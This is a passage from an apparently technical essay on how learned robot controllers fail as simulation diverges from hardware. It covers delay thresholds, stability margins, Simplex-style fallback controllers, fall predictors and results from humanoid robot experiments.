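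How fast deviations grow depends on the plant and the network. If a deviation grows by 10% per command, 1 millimetre becomes about 12 centimetres after 50 commands, which take one second on a typical legged robot, and nearly 14 metres after two seconds. If each command instead added 1 millimetre, the deviation would be about 5 centimetres after one second and 10 centimetres after two.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that error can grow exponentially in this way even in control systems that look harmless, when both the expert and the copy are simple, smooth functions. For networks that select from a fixed list of actions, as a language model does with its next word, the error grows at most as a power of the task's length, so experience with chatbots is a poor guide to imitation learning on motors. If the plant itself may be unstable, no method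 that learns from recordings alone can avoid exponential growth.

The paper also identifies two ways to reduce the compounding of errors when the plant is stable. One is to use a more elaborate network. The other is to train on recordings in which the expert passes through a wide enough range of situations, presumably because the network then also learns how to recover from small deviations.

These worst-case results show that bad cases exist, but not how common they are among real robots. They also don't cover controllers like HoST and ANYmal's, which were trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where they repeatedly faced the consequences of their own mistakes. However, those controllers learned to recover on the simulated plant, and a recovery that works there may come too late on a machine with more delay.

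### A fast lap close to the limit

The loss of margin matters more if the usual measures of performance don't show it, as happens in car racing according to *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (Maghsoumi and Fallah, 2026). A racing car gains time by driving close to the limit of its tyres' grip, where a small modelling error or a few milliseconds of delay can make it lose control, but its lap time doesn't show how close to that limit it was. Maghsoumi and Fallah recommend also recording how abruptly the car steers, how hard its controller works the actuators, and how often it reaches the edge of the track or its actuators' maximum output.

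Maghsoumi and Fallah also describe a *performance flip*, in which the controller that ranks first in simulation does worse than the others on the real car. They attribute this to controllers that exploit flaws in the simulator, such as unrealistically smooth dynamics. The ranking can also reverse for the cart on its rail, without any such flaw. In a simulator with a 20-millisecond delay, a controller with k = 10 brings the cart back more than twice as fast as one with k = 5, so anyone choosing by speed would pick it. On a real cart with a 170-millisecond delay, the k = 10 controller is unstable, while the k = 5 controller oscillates briefly and settles, with each swing about 11% of the size of the one a cycle earlier.

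Maghsoumi and Fallah also argue that problems which look acceptable one at a time can together cause instability. In the cart example, a 60-millisecond delay in the camera, the computer or the motor would be harmless on its own, and the cart would stay stable with any two of these delays, but all three add up to 180 milliseconds, which is past the threshold. They add that rare long delays often matter more than the average, so a team that reports only the average may miss the cause of its crashes.

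How often racing controllers flip or abruptly lose performance is unknown. The paper's graph of performance dropping sharply with delay is a conceptual sketch without measurements, and the paper gives no count of flips. All six racing projects it compares ran on real cars, but only three fully addressed computing time and delay. The paper presents graceful degradation as a design goal, one expected of moderate controllers with predictable timing.

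### Measuring the margin in advance

The best reply to all this is that a threshold is measurable. Doyle himself drew the practical conclusion that designers must test the margins of each design. On the cart, an engineer would do it like this:

1. Run the controller at the machine's normal delay and give the cart a small nudge.
2. Hold every command back by a further 10 milliseconds in software and repeat.
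3. After each step, compare successive swings.
4. Stop when each swing is half as large as the last, well before the swings start to grow.

If the machine's own delay is 100 milliseconds, the test ends after two or three steps, when the delay reaches about 125 milliseconds. The engineer learns that the margin is small without crossing the threshold. The engineer can also measure the margin in gain by multiplying every command by 1.1, then 1.2, and so on. For the cart with a 100-millisecond delay, this margin is 57%.

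Testing in the simulator is cheaper and puts nothing at risk, but it measures the margin of the simulated plant. If the simulator leaves out 50 milliseconds of delay, the measured margin is 50 milliseconds too large. Testing on hardware avoids this error but may break the hardware.

Truong, Nguyen and Doan (2026), in *Learning and Control in Physically Coupled Dynamical Systems*, ran a simple version of this test on a neural network. Their machine is a pendulum that has to be swung up and balanced by a rotating arm, mounted on a board that tilts underneath it. The network trained entirely in simulation, with the motor's strength, friction, delay and other quantities varied around values measured on the hardware. The researchers then ran 500 simulated attempts for each combination of delay and board motion:

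| Board motion | Success at 5 ms delay | Success at 10 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| Still | 98.6% | 97.4% |
| Tilting in two directions, slowest | 95.8% | 85.6% |
| Tilting in two directions, faster | 92.0% | 81.6% |
| Tilting in two directions, fastest | 85.8% | 71.8% |

Doubling the delay barely mattered when the board was still, but roughly doubled the failures when it moved fastest, from 71 to 141 out of 500. Failures rose gradually with delay, and how much delay the controller could tolerate clearly depended on what else was happening to the machine. On the real pendulum, with a delay of about 5 milliseconds, the network kept the pole within 10 degrees of upright about 99.5% of the time in two recordings, one with the board still and one with it moving. In the second, the board moved only about half as fast as in the hardest simulated case.

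This is good evidence for varied training, but it doesn't locate a threshold. Both delays were within the range that the network had trained on, so the test measured only how performance changed with delay inside that range. Nobody raised the delay to 15 or 20 milliseconds to see where balancing became impossible. A similar test of a humanoid's success rate under added delay belongs with the record of legged robots.

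A second network on the same machine failed much more abruptly. It tilted the board to steer a marble through a maze, and it had learned this on the hardware with the pendulum switched off. Truong and colleagues then switched the pendulum on. The success rate had averaged 56% over the previous 300 attempts, and it fell to a low of about 4% over 25 attempts. Most failures came within seconds of the start. The network kept learning and, after 69 attempts and some 51 minutes, was doing slightly better than before. The two networks differ in task, training method and type of disturbance, so the comparison can't show that varied training caused the difference. Dozens of failed attempts were also acceptable here because each one only dropped a marble into a hole.

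A linear controller's margin is a single number that holds everywhere, but a neural network has no single gain k. Its commands may change gently with tilt while the robot is nearly upright and steeply when it leans, so the margin can differ between standing and mid-step, or between a nudge and a hard shove. A test measures the margin only for the postures and pushes tested. Trying every combination on hardware is impractical, because ten values each for delay, motor strength, friction, load and push would require 100,000 runs.

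Researchers have therefore tried to prove stability for a range of plants at once. In *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021) trained a network to compute a *certificate*, a quantity that works like stored energy. It is zero at the goal and high in unsafe states, and the controller may choose only commands that reduce it. If it always falls, the plant must reach its goal safely. When unknowns such as friction enter the equations in a simple way, checking their extreme values covers all the values in between, so a valid certificate would hold for every plant in the stated range.

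Making it valid everywhere was difficult. Training enforced the condition only at randomly sampled states, and plots of the results showed small violations at scattered other states. Dawson and colleagues argued that such sparse violations cause only temporary overshoots, and their simulated cars, drones and satellites performed well. But they conceded that good performance does not replace rigorous verification, and they tested nothing on hardware. Their method also assumes equations that cannot include a delay, so it could not have certified the cart.

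## The case that safe failure has to be built around the controller

It is hard to prove that a neural network will stabilise every plant in a range, as the scattered violations in Dawson and colleagues' certificates show. Engineers can instead surround an unverified network with a simpler system that takes over before a mistake becomes irreversible. Aviation engineers call this *run time assurance*. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), Hobbs, Mote and colleagues consider it to be becoming the dominant way to keep real autonomous systems safe.

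On this view, whether a network fails gracefully or abruptly depends on the system it runs in. If a network suddenly fails when the delay rises by 10 milliseconds, an unprotected robot will fall over, but a robot with a fallback controller that takes over in time will stand still until an engineer can attend to it.

### How Simplex works

The best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha of the University of Illinois published in 2001. It switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral work Sha supervised, describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

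Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with the task of sorting a list. Suppose we have a fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify and a slow one that has been proven correct. The fast program runs first, with a time limit, and is only allowed to reorder the items. A checker then checks whether the result is in order, which takes far less work than sorting. If the result is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list. The output is therefore always correct, and the fast program can at worst cause a delay.

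A motor command is harder to check, because often nobody knows what the correct command would have been. Sha's system therefore checks the command's effect. It rejects any command that might take the plant outside the range in which the simple controller can stabilise it, and accepts all others.

A plant can be outside that range before anything has visibly gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but it can't brake in time. A car that can slow down at a rate a and is a distance d from the wall can stop in time only if its speed is at most √(2ad). With a = 8 metres per second squared and d = 25 metres, the limit is 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h.

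In each control cycle, a Simplex system that checks by prediction does the following:

1. The learned controller reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses a model of the plant to calculate the state that the command would lead to.
3. Starting from that state, the monitor simulates the fallback controller. It checks that the plant stays within its limits and ends up somewhere it can remain, such as at rest.
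4. If the simulated recovery works, the command goes to the motors.
5. If the recovery fails, the fallback controller takes over from the present state, which passed the same check one cycle earlier.

If the model is right, a plant that starts in a recoverable state always stays in one. This holds whatever the learned controller does, so engineers don't have to repeat the argument when they retrain the network. That is a large advantage where the required failure rates are too low to test. Commercial aviation, for example, has to guard against any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, and a robot whose fallback took over every few seconds would get little work done.

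According to Sha, the simple controller must be protected from corruption by faults in the complex software, run on time, and work correctly despite the faults that the designers planned for. The balancing policy in Ding and colleagues' humanoid cell, which ran on ordinary onboard hardware, would have trouble meeting any of these conditions.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. A secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the older laws can stabilise. If it fails within that range, the aircraft loses some performance but the pilots can still fly it.

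### An aircraft that takes over from its pilot

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning his F-16 at nearly 9 g. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. At the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use this case to introduce run time assurance, with the pilot in the place of the complex controller.

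On the F-16, Auto GCAS has only one recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. It continually predicts the path this manoeuvre would take and acts when the path, plus a buffer, meets the terrain. Engineers can test a single fixed manoeuvre thoroughly, and pilots already know it from training.

The designers took the timing from a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and dive angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. A rescue counts as nuisance-free if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would have pulled up by then.

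Preventing collisions ranked third among Auto GCAS's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Pilots can switch the system off, and one told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. A safeguard with too many false alarms may therefore be off when it is needed.

### How quickly a robot falls

A balancing robot has less than the F-16's ten seconds. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres up, it behaves for small leans like a pendulum standing on its end. Let x be how far the centre of mass is in front of the ankles. If nothing corrects the lean, gravity makes it grow according to

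d²x/dt² = x/T², with T = √(0.9/9.81) ≈ 0.30 seconds.

A robot that starts at rest with a lean of x₀ has a lean of x₀ cosh(t/T) after t seconds, so the lean is soon nearly tripling every 0.3 seconds. A 1 cm lean reaches 30 cm in about 1.2 seconds, and a 5 cm lean in about 0.75 seconds. From 30 cm, a rigid body of this height takes only about another half second to hit the floor. Detecting the lean when it is a tenth of the size gains only 0.7 seconds.

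Suppose a person needs one second to notice the lean, decide that it is not part of normal movement and press a stop button. By then the 5 cm lean has passed 30 cm, and the 1 cm lean has grown to about 14 cm. Someone who needs only half a second would press the button while both leans were still below 14 cm, but that cuts the power and the robot falls anyway. In some incidents with real robots, operators could not stop the machine at all.

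A monitor can react faster, but it also has to act before the robot is beyond recovery. With its feet planted, the robot can push on the ground only somewhere under its feet. If it pushes at a distance p in front of the ankles, the equation becomes d²x/dt² = (x − p)/T². The lean x and its speed v can then be combined into one number,

ξ = x + Tv,

which changes at the rate (ξ − p)/T. If the toes reach 10 cm forward, p can be at most 10 cm, so the robot can bring ξ back only while it is below 10 cm. A robot leaning 5 cm and moving forward at 10 cm per second has ξ = 8 cm and can recover. At 20 cm per second, ξ is 11 cm, and the robot must take a step, grab something or fall.

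Any delay between the alarm and the fallback controller's first push lowers this limit, because ξ keeps growing during the delay. The table gives the largest ξ at which an alarm still comes in time for two cases. In one, the failed controller goes slack and pushes at the ankles. In the other, it pushes as hard as it can in the wrong direction, from heels that reach 10 cm back.

| Delay before the fallback acts | Failed controller goes slack | Failed controller pushes the wrong way |
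|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 9.4 cm | 8.7 cm |
| 100 ms | 7.2 cm | 4.4 cm |
| 200 ms | 5.2 cm | 0.3 cm |
| 420 ms | 2.5 cm | Never in time |
| 1 s | 0.4 cm | Never in time |

A controller pushing the wrong way can take even a perfectly upright robot past the limit in 0.21 seconds. A robot that can step has more margin, but the calculation shows why the fallback has to be automatic. Some controlled systems are faster still, such as the plasma in the DIII-D fusion machine, where a conventional vertical stabiliser works beneath the learned controller.

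### Predicting a fall

*Standing Tall* (Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai, 2025) describes a fall predictor for Digit, a two-legged robot that is 1.6 metres tall and weighs 48 kilograms. Forty times a second, a small neural network uses the last ten readings to predict whether the robot will fall and, if so, how soon. In simulated pushes to the back, it raised the alarm 0.42 seconds after the push on average, leaving 1.17 seconds before the fall, with no false alarms. Switching to the manufacturer's controller then saved the robot in 97% of the runs that would otherwise have ended in a fall.

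These 0.42 seconds are not directly comparable with the delays in the table, because Digit's ordinary controller kept trying to balance during that time and some of the pushes built up gradually. But they show that a monitor for a standing robot can leave time for a real recovery.

The predictor did worse on pushes it had not trained on. Prabhakaran and colleagues generated 3,200 more runs with pushes at 16 points on the body, and the false alarm rate rose to 8% overall and 13% for pushes to the sides. Further training on side pushes brought the rate back to almost zero but slowed the alarm to about 0.59 seconds.

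The researchers pushed the real Digit robot with a pole 14 times, and the predictor raised seven alarms. Nobody knows how many were false, because the recovery controller took over each time and the robot might have stayed upright without it. Measuring the false alarm rate on hardware would mean ignoring some alarms and letting the robot fall.

In SafeFall, Meng and colleagues trained their predictor for the Unitree G1 on 65,536 simulated falls and tested it on another 16,384. It is a small network with a memory of recent states, and each judgement takes under half a millisecond. How much of each recorded fall the researchers labelled as falling determined how early the alarm came and how often it was wrong:

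| Final stretch labelled as falling | Stable states misjudged | Average time from alarm to impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.04% | 0.29 s |
| 0.2 s | 0.06% | 0.41 s |
| 0.4 s | 0.16% | 0.70 s |

A false alarm on this robot interrupts the task and makes a healthy robot throw itself to the floor. The predictor makes 50 judgements a second, or 180,000 an hour, so a false alarm rate of 0.06% per judgement would mean 108 false alarms an hour. The real number would probably be much lower, because errors tend to come in clusters and the simulated robots were shoved and tripped far more often than a robot at work. There were no false alarms in push tests on the real G1, though Meng and colleagues don't give the number of pushes.

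### Recovering, or falling well

In a 2022 Google project, Yang and colleagues applied a version of Simplex to a four-legged robot that was learning to walk on real hardware. A monitor switched control to a recovery policy when the robot's height and tilt placed it in a set of states close to falling. They first derived this set from the foot positions that could still save the robot, using reasoning similar to that behind ξ, and then adjusted it on the real robot while a random policy was in control. The recovery policy stayed in control until an approximate model predicted that the robot would remain safe.

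The robot learned an energy-saving walk and a narrow "catwalk" gait without falling, but fell four times while learning to balance on two diagonally opposite legs. Yang doesn't report the number of attempts, so we can't calculate a failure rate. Use of the recovery policy dropped from 20% to almost nothing as the robot learned the energy-saving walk, but only from about 82.5% to 67.5% for two-legged balancing, so the robot still relied heavily on the recovery policy for that task.

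Unlike Sha's simple controller, this recovery policy was partly a learned network. Yang also reports that the theoretical analysis ignored uncertainty in the model and that the team tuned some of the switching rules by hand. The results are good evidence that a well-chosen switch prevents most falls, but they don't provide the guarantee that Simplex does when its assumptions hold.

SafeFall is for unavoidable falls. When an alarm comes 0.41 seconds before impact, a body falling like the pendulum has already leaned past 30 cm, and the robot can control only how it lands. Meng and colleagues trained a second policy to protect the head and hands by making the penalties for hitting them a thousand times larger than those for hitting parts such as a shoulder.

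In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the robot hit its head or hands 99% of the time when the walking controller kept running through the impact. Letting the joints go soft, with only some damping, reduced this to 56%, and the protective policy reduced it to 0.7%. On the real robot, the protective policy cut the peak impulse by 22% compared with soft joints.

### Failures that take longer

Robot arms usually allow more time, and their failures are more varied. An arm putting a square part on a peg may drop it, miss the peg or leave the part tilted. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* that nobody can list all these failures in advance, so they built a detector, FAIL-Detect, that learns only from successful runs. It monitors controllers that imitate human demonstrations.

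The detector first turns the camera images and arm positions into a score for how unusual the situation is. In the version that worked best, a network learns to convert observations from successful runs into random numbers centred on zero. The score is an observation's squared distance from zero, which is large when the observation is unfamiliar.

A method called *conformal prediction* then sets the alarm threshold. The researchers record the scores from a separate set of successful runs and use them to set a time-varying limit that a chosen share of such runs stays below. If the share is 95%, about 5% of later successful runs should set off a false alarm, as long as they resemble the recorded ones. The guarantee does not cover how many failures the detector misses.

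In tests on simulated and real arms, FAIL-Detect was faster and more accurate than earlier detectors. But unusual situations don't always end in failure. Xu and colleagues gave a towel-folding robot a crumpled towel with a blue spatula next to it, neither of which had appeared in training. The robot usually failed, but it could succeed. An unnecessary alarm does little harm here, because an arm can normally stop and wait for someone to look.

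### The monitor can share the simulator's errors

The Simplex guarantee depends on a model of the plant, and Hobbs and colleagues state that the guarantee no longer holds if the real plant differs significantly from that model. If the same simulator produced both the learned controller and the monitor's model, a single error in the simulator may cause both the controller and the monitor to fail.

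Suppose the fallback on the pendulum robot needs 70 milliseconds to act but is simulated with a delay of only 20. The monitor then allows ξ to reach 9.4 cm if the failed controller goes slack, whereas the real limit is 7.9 cm. Between those two values, the monitor would classify as safe a state from which the robot can no longer recover. The missing delay may also be why the learned controller is failing.

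Engineers can reduce this risk by adding a buffer, or by making the monitor predict a range of possible paths and requiring all of them to be safe. The monitor's model is also easier to get right than the simulator, because it only needs to predict how the fallback controller behaves over a short time. Engineers can check those predictions by triggering the fallback on purpose while the robot hangs from a tether. Adjusting Yang's trigger set on the real robot served a similar purpose. Prediction gets harder the longer the recovery takes, so a fallback that reaches safety quickly is also easier to check.

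Learned detectors are more prone to this problem. SafeFall's predictor needs retraining whenever the robot gets a walking controller with a different gait, although its protective policy worked with one such controller without changes. The predictor therefore lacks a main advantage of Simplex, whose safeguard doesn't depend on the controller it guards.

### Some machines have no safe state

An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so Hobbs and colleagues allow a recovery to end in a movement instead of a standstill. A fixed-wing aircraft can circle in clear airspace, and a spacecraft can stay in an orbit that keeps it away from other spacecraft. The plant must be able to continue that way without running into anything.

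The equivalent for a biped is to stand still and balanced, but if its sensors, motors or computer fail, the best it can do is fall protectively, and SafeFall works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground. Meng and colleagues point out that stairs and ledges often cause the worst damage. A robot that loses its balance on a staircase above a person has no good fallback, so the only protection is to keep the robot and the person apart beforehand. The objection therefore holds for some machines in some places, and a better monitor would not change that.

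### Switching can do harm

Alternating between two controllers can make a plant unstable even if each controller stabilises it alone. Suppose a plant has two errors, a and b. At each step, controller A halves both errors but also adds twice the previous b to a. Controller B halves both but adds twice the previous a to b. Either controller alone eventually shrinks both errors towards zero. But if a starts at 1 and b at 0, and the controllers alternate beginning with B, a is 4.25 after two steps and about 19 after four.

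The full Simplex check prevents this if its model is right, because it never allows a command that leads outside the recoverable states. A switch triggered by a simple alarm lacks this protection. Even a stable system can flip back and forth at the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this may wear out the actuators, a silent failure that the safeguard itself would have caused.

One remedy is to keep the fallback in control for a while, as Auto GCAS does by holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. Another is to blend the two commands near the boundary. A more elaborate method, *active set invariance filtering*, calculates at each moment the command closest to the learned controller's that still keeps the plant recoverable. Its corrections are smooth, but it takes more computing and requires knowing how the plant's motion changes with each command.

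Dag, Angleraud and colleagues (2021), in *Monolithic vs. hybrid controller for multi-objective Sim-to-Real learning*, tested a switch without a recoverability check. Their robot arm had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. It used one learned controller for reaching and switched to another, trained mainly to avoid collisions, when the obstacle came too close, without checking whether the arm could still get out of the way. In 50 runs on the real arm, this system reached the target 29 times and collided 18 times. A single network trained for both goals reached the target 12 times and collided 28 times. Switching clearly helped, but the arm still collided far too often to be safe.

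A badly designed safeguard can itself cause failures. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) compared five learned controllers that balanced a pole on a simulated cart. One had a safety layer that corrected its commands to keep the cart's position and the pole's angle within limits. The layer could enforce only one limit at a time, so enforcing one could violate the other. This controller did poorly even without disturbances, while the other four did well.

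### A standard for balancing robots

Makers of balancing robots do not yet have a published standard for what a safe fallback must do. BSI, Britain's standards body, explained the gap in the older standards in its notice of the new project. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes actively balanced machines, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't apply to industrial settings.

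ISO 25785-1, which is meant to fill this gap, is still a committee draft. It would normally go through a draft for wider enquiry and a final vote before ISO could publish it. According to Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, the project was approved in May 2025, more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, and publication is planned for about May 2028 (ZDNet Korea, *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, 2026). Europe also plans to adopt the standard, and DIN, the German standards body, lists January 2026 as the start date for that project.

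The standard will cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It will not cover home robots or robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. A second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into their sites.

Manufacturers are not waiting for it. According to an industry ministry official cited in Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard barring humanoid robots* (2026), China produced more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 and expected to make over 100,000 by the end of the year.

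## What happened with legged and humanoid robots

Although humanoid robots are now in mass production, the evidence on how they fail comes mainly from laboratories. Researchers there have recorded falls, shaking legs and broken motors, but they have seldom recorded the hours or number of runs needed to calculate failure rates.

### Thirty-eight falls

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Berkeley Humanoid*, describe a robot they designed to survive falls. It weighs 16 kilograms, stands 0.85 metres tall and has no arms. During the project they recorded 38 outdoor falls: 15 on unpaved roads, 14 on grass, 6 on stone brick and 3 on a running track. They traced the only two hardware failures to loose screws and glue. After most falls, the robot was running its controller again within 3 to 5 seconds.

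The 38 falls happened during testing and debugging, not in the experiments that the paper presents. Liao and colleagues don't give the total hours, the distance or the number of controllers they tried, so the fall rate is unknown. Their longest reported walk lasted 10 minutes and covered 364 metres.

While the robot stayed up, it performed only a little worse than in simulation. Its average forward speed error over a 60-second trial was 0.058 metres per second, compared with 0.051 in the simulator, and its sideways error was about a third larger. This degradation was graceful, but the robot also fell 38 times.

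The gap was small mostly because of the hardware. Most motors sit directly at the joints, without springs or linkages that are hard to simulate, and the communication delay is at most 2 milliseconds. Liao and colleagues reduced the mismatch itself, rather than training a network to tolerate a lot of it, by measuring each motor's friction and taking its rotor inertia from their own CAD files. They randomized both values only narrowly.

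The lack of damage has much to do with the robot's small size. If each robot's centre of mass is at half its height, this one falls with about 67 joules of energy, while a Unitree G1, at 35 kilograms and 1.35 metres, falls with about 230. A full-size humanoid would probably need more than two minor repairs after 38 falls.

### 177 motions without a fall

The best recent result on hardware comes from the University of Bonn, where Memmesheimer and Behnke (2026), in *Sample, Simulate, Select*, had a G1 act out written descriptions of movements. They used SONIC, a learned controller released by NVIDIA that makes the G1 follow a given motion, and trained nothing themselves. They chose the motions as follows:

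1. An existing text-to-motion model produced eight human motions for each of 200 descriptions.
2. A program converted each motion into joint angles for the G1.
3. The researchers simulated all 1,600 motions with the same controller that would later run on the robot.
4. For each description, they kept the motion that the simulated robot performed best, and rejected it if even that one ended in a fall.
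5. They also refused any motion in which the simulated pelvis sank below half a metre.

In simulation, 282 of the 1,600 motions ended in a fall. For 21 descriptions, mostly of squatting and bending, all eight motions ended in a fall. That left one motion for each of the other 179 descriptions, and the height rule removed two in which the robot knelt. The real G1 performed each of the remaining 177 once and finished every one standing.

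The operator judged 21 of the 177 unstable, a label that covered visible wobbling and motions the robot didn't perform as described. In 15 of the 19 jumping motions, for example, the robot never left the ground, which is a harmless failure.

The simulator also predicted which motions would be unstable. The pelvis's maximum tilt averaged 14 degrees in the unstable motions and 8 degrees in the others, both in simulation and on the robot. In randomly chosen pairs of one unstable and one stable motion, the unstable one had the larger simulated tilt 94% of the time. An engineer could therefore have flagged most of the unstable motions before switching on the robot.

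Because the motions were pre-selected in simulation, the 177 successes show only that the robot can nearly always perform a motion that passes in this simulator. How often the controller would stay upright on whatever someone asked of it remains unknown. If the researchers had used the first motion generated for each description, 33 of 200 would have ended in a fall in simulation. They never ran those motions on the robot, so nobody knows how many would have made it fall.

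The two kneeling motions are the exception. In simulation, the robot performed them without falling, with its pelvis down to 0.46 metres. Memmesheimer and Behnke lowered their height limit and tried both on the real G1, but each time the robot became unstable on the way down and did not recover. The simulation results were therefore wrong for 2 of 179 motions, both at the edge of the range that had passed in simulation. This would fit an abrupt drop in performance near that height, though two trials are weak evidence.

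The G1 recovered from all 21 wobbles without putting any load on the gantry, an overhead frame that would have caught it. But every motion ran on the gantry first, and only a subset that looked safe there ran again without it. The paper doesn't give the size of that subset. The runs without the gantry had therefore passed two rounds of selection, and the study can't show what a fall would have damaged.

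### Twenty milliseconds more

A second team ran into trouble when it adapted SONIC to another robot. Kolesnichenko, Cardenas and Kim (2026), in *SONIC-K1*, retrained it for the Booster K1, a smaller humanoid with 22 powered joints, on a single graphics processor instead of SONIC's 128. The training simulator had no delay between a command and the motor's response. Before going to the robot, they checked the controller in a different simulator, changing one condition at a time and running 200 motions for each setting:

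| Change to the simulated robot | Motions completed |
|---|---|
| Joint stiffness and damping at 60% to 140% of normal | At least 98.0% |
| Motors at 70% of their strength | At least 98.0% |
| Extra load of 2 kg | At least 98.0% |
| Frequent pushes, up to three times as hard as in training | 97.0% |
| Commands 20 ms late | 98.5% |
| Commands 40 ms late | 56.0% |

The curve of performance against mismatch, J(m), is almost flat here for every kind of mismatch except delay. Someone who tested every kind except delay would have concluded that this controller was robust.

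Performance is much worse with a delay of 40 milliseconds than with 20, but two measurements can't show whether it declines gradually or abruptly in between. Each motion may have its own threshold, like the cart on its rail, and a single success rate over 200 motions would hide those thresholds. The size of the fall also depends on the test. In a test with 1,985 motions, a different definition of success, realistic torque limits and sensor noise, the success rate fell from 95.5% at 20 milliseconds to 76.7% at 40.

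The real K1, hanging on a safety belt, squatted and moved its arms smoothly, but its legs shook when it stepped or turned. Kolesnichenko and colleagues had no motion-capture system to measure how far it strayed from the intended motion, but the failure was easy to see. They reported no damage.

Two attempted fixes did not work. Increasing the damping of the joints helped in simulation, so an engineer relying on the simulator would have kept the change, but it made the real robot worse. Further training on one failing motion didn't help on the hardware either.

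The shaking resembles that of a control loop close to its delay threshold, but the torque limits in training were also wrong. The simulated knee motors could produce 112 newton-metres, while the robot's software caps them at 40. Adding the caps alone made little difference in simulation, which points towards delay, but the paper doesn't report the robot's real delay. The likely cause is some form of mismatch between the simulated and real actuators, as it was for ANYmal's two failed controllers.

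Kolesnichenko and colleagues then retrained the controller for about nine hours with the real torque limits, random delays of up to 40 milliseconds, varied joint gains and a penalty for running close to the torque limit. At a delay of 40 milliseconds, success in simulation rose from 76.7% to 96.6%, and the shaking stopped in their runs on the K1. They made all four changes at once, so it isn't clear which one mattered. With no delay, the average position error rose from 15.4 to 17.1 millimetres, a small loss of accuracy of the kind that domain randomization usually causes.

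### Motors that overheat

Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, broke two G1 robots with controllers that could follow their motions. They were teaching the robot to copy athletes' jumps, kicks and goal celebrations. After training in simulation, they recorded how the real robot moved and trained a second network to correct the simulator:

next simulated state = simulator(current state, command + correction).

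For example, if the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, the correction reduces the leg commands until the simulated robot can't jump either. Training then continues in the corrected simulator, and the controller later runs on the real robot without the correction network.

The robot's tracking errors were gradual. During a kick, its joints were on average 61 millimetres from their target positions before the correction and 50 millimetres afterwards. For a celebration movement that the correction network had not trained on, the error fell from 159 to 112 millimetres.

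Gao and colleagues attribute the damage, which happened while they were collecting these recordings, to very dynamic motions that quickly overheated the joint motors. They write in one place that two robots broke and in another that the robots were broken "to some extent", and they don't describe the damage or say how many hours of use preceded it. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recordings, so the team settled for 100 and corrected only the four ankle joints.

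Nothing in this account blames instability or model mismatch in the usual sense. The simulator lacked a variable. A motor's heat output grows roughly with the square of its torque. The largest motor in the Berkeley robot can produce 81.1 newton-metres briefly and 34.2 continuously, so at full torque it generates about

(81.1 / 34.2)² ≈ 5.6

times as much heat as it can get rid of. It can therefore run at full torque for at most 18% of the time, and only if it rests for the remainder.

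Suppose a jump needs full torque for 0.3 seconds. Jumping every three seconds produces about 56% of the heat that the motor can shed. Jumping every second produces about 170%, so the motor gets hotter until something fails. If the jumps are equally accurate, a score based on tracking error would be the same in both cases. Gao and colleagues' training score penalised torques above the limit but had no term for temperature. Liao and colleagues list heat protection among the features that simulators should include in future.

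*FALCON* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) shows how engineers can keep a simulator from requiring more torque than a robot's joints can produce. Zhang and colleagues trained humanoids to carry loads, open doors and pull carts with forces of up to 100 newtons. In training, the simulator pulled on the robot's hands in random directions. If it pulled harder than the real joints could resist, the controller would learn to rely on torque that the robot doesn't have. They warn that this can lead to unsafe behaviour on the real machine, particularly in robots with weak wrists such as the G1.

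They therefore calculated the largest permissible force for each arm position. Suppose an elbow can produce 20 newton-metres and needs 5 of them to hold up the forearm. If the hand is 0.25 metres from the elbow, the hand can bear another (20 − 5) / 0.25 = 60 newtons. The simulator makes this calculation for every joint in the arm and uses the smallest result. In simulated tests with large forces, a controller trained this way had about 40% less error in its upper-body joints than one trained with forces that ignored the limits.

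This precaution covers how hard a joint pulls, but not for how long. A robot holding a 60-newton load at the limit of its elbow would satisfy the rule in every time step while its motor kept heating up. The simulator would also have to track temperature to catch that.

### A file that passed every check

At the Tokyo company Arithmer, a G1 humanoid trembled, veered and fell because of an error in a file. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (Shehata, 2026) describes teaching the robot the Awa Odori, a Japanese festival dance, from a single video. The routine lasts 43 seconds and includes long stretches with the arms raised and frequent steps on one leg. Shehata tested eleven versions of the controller on the robot.

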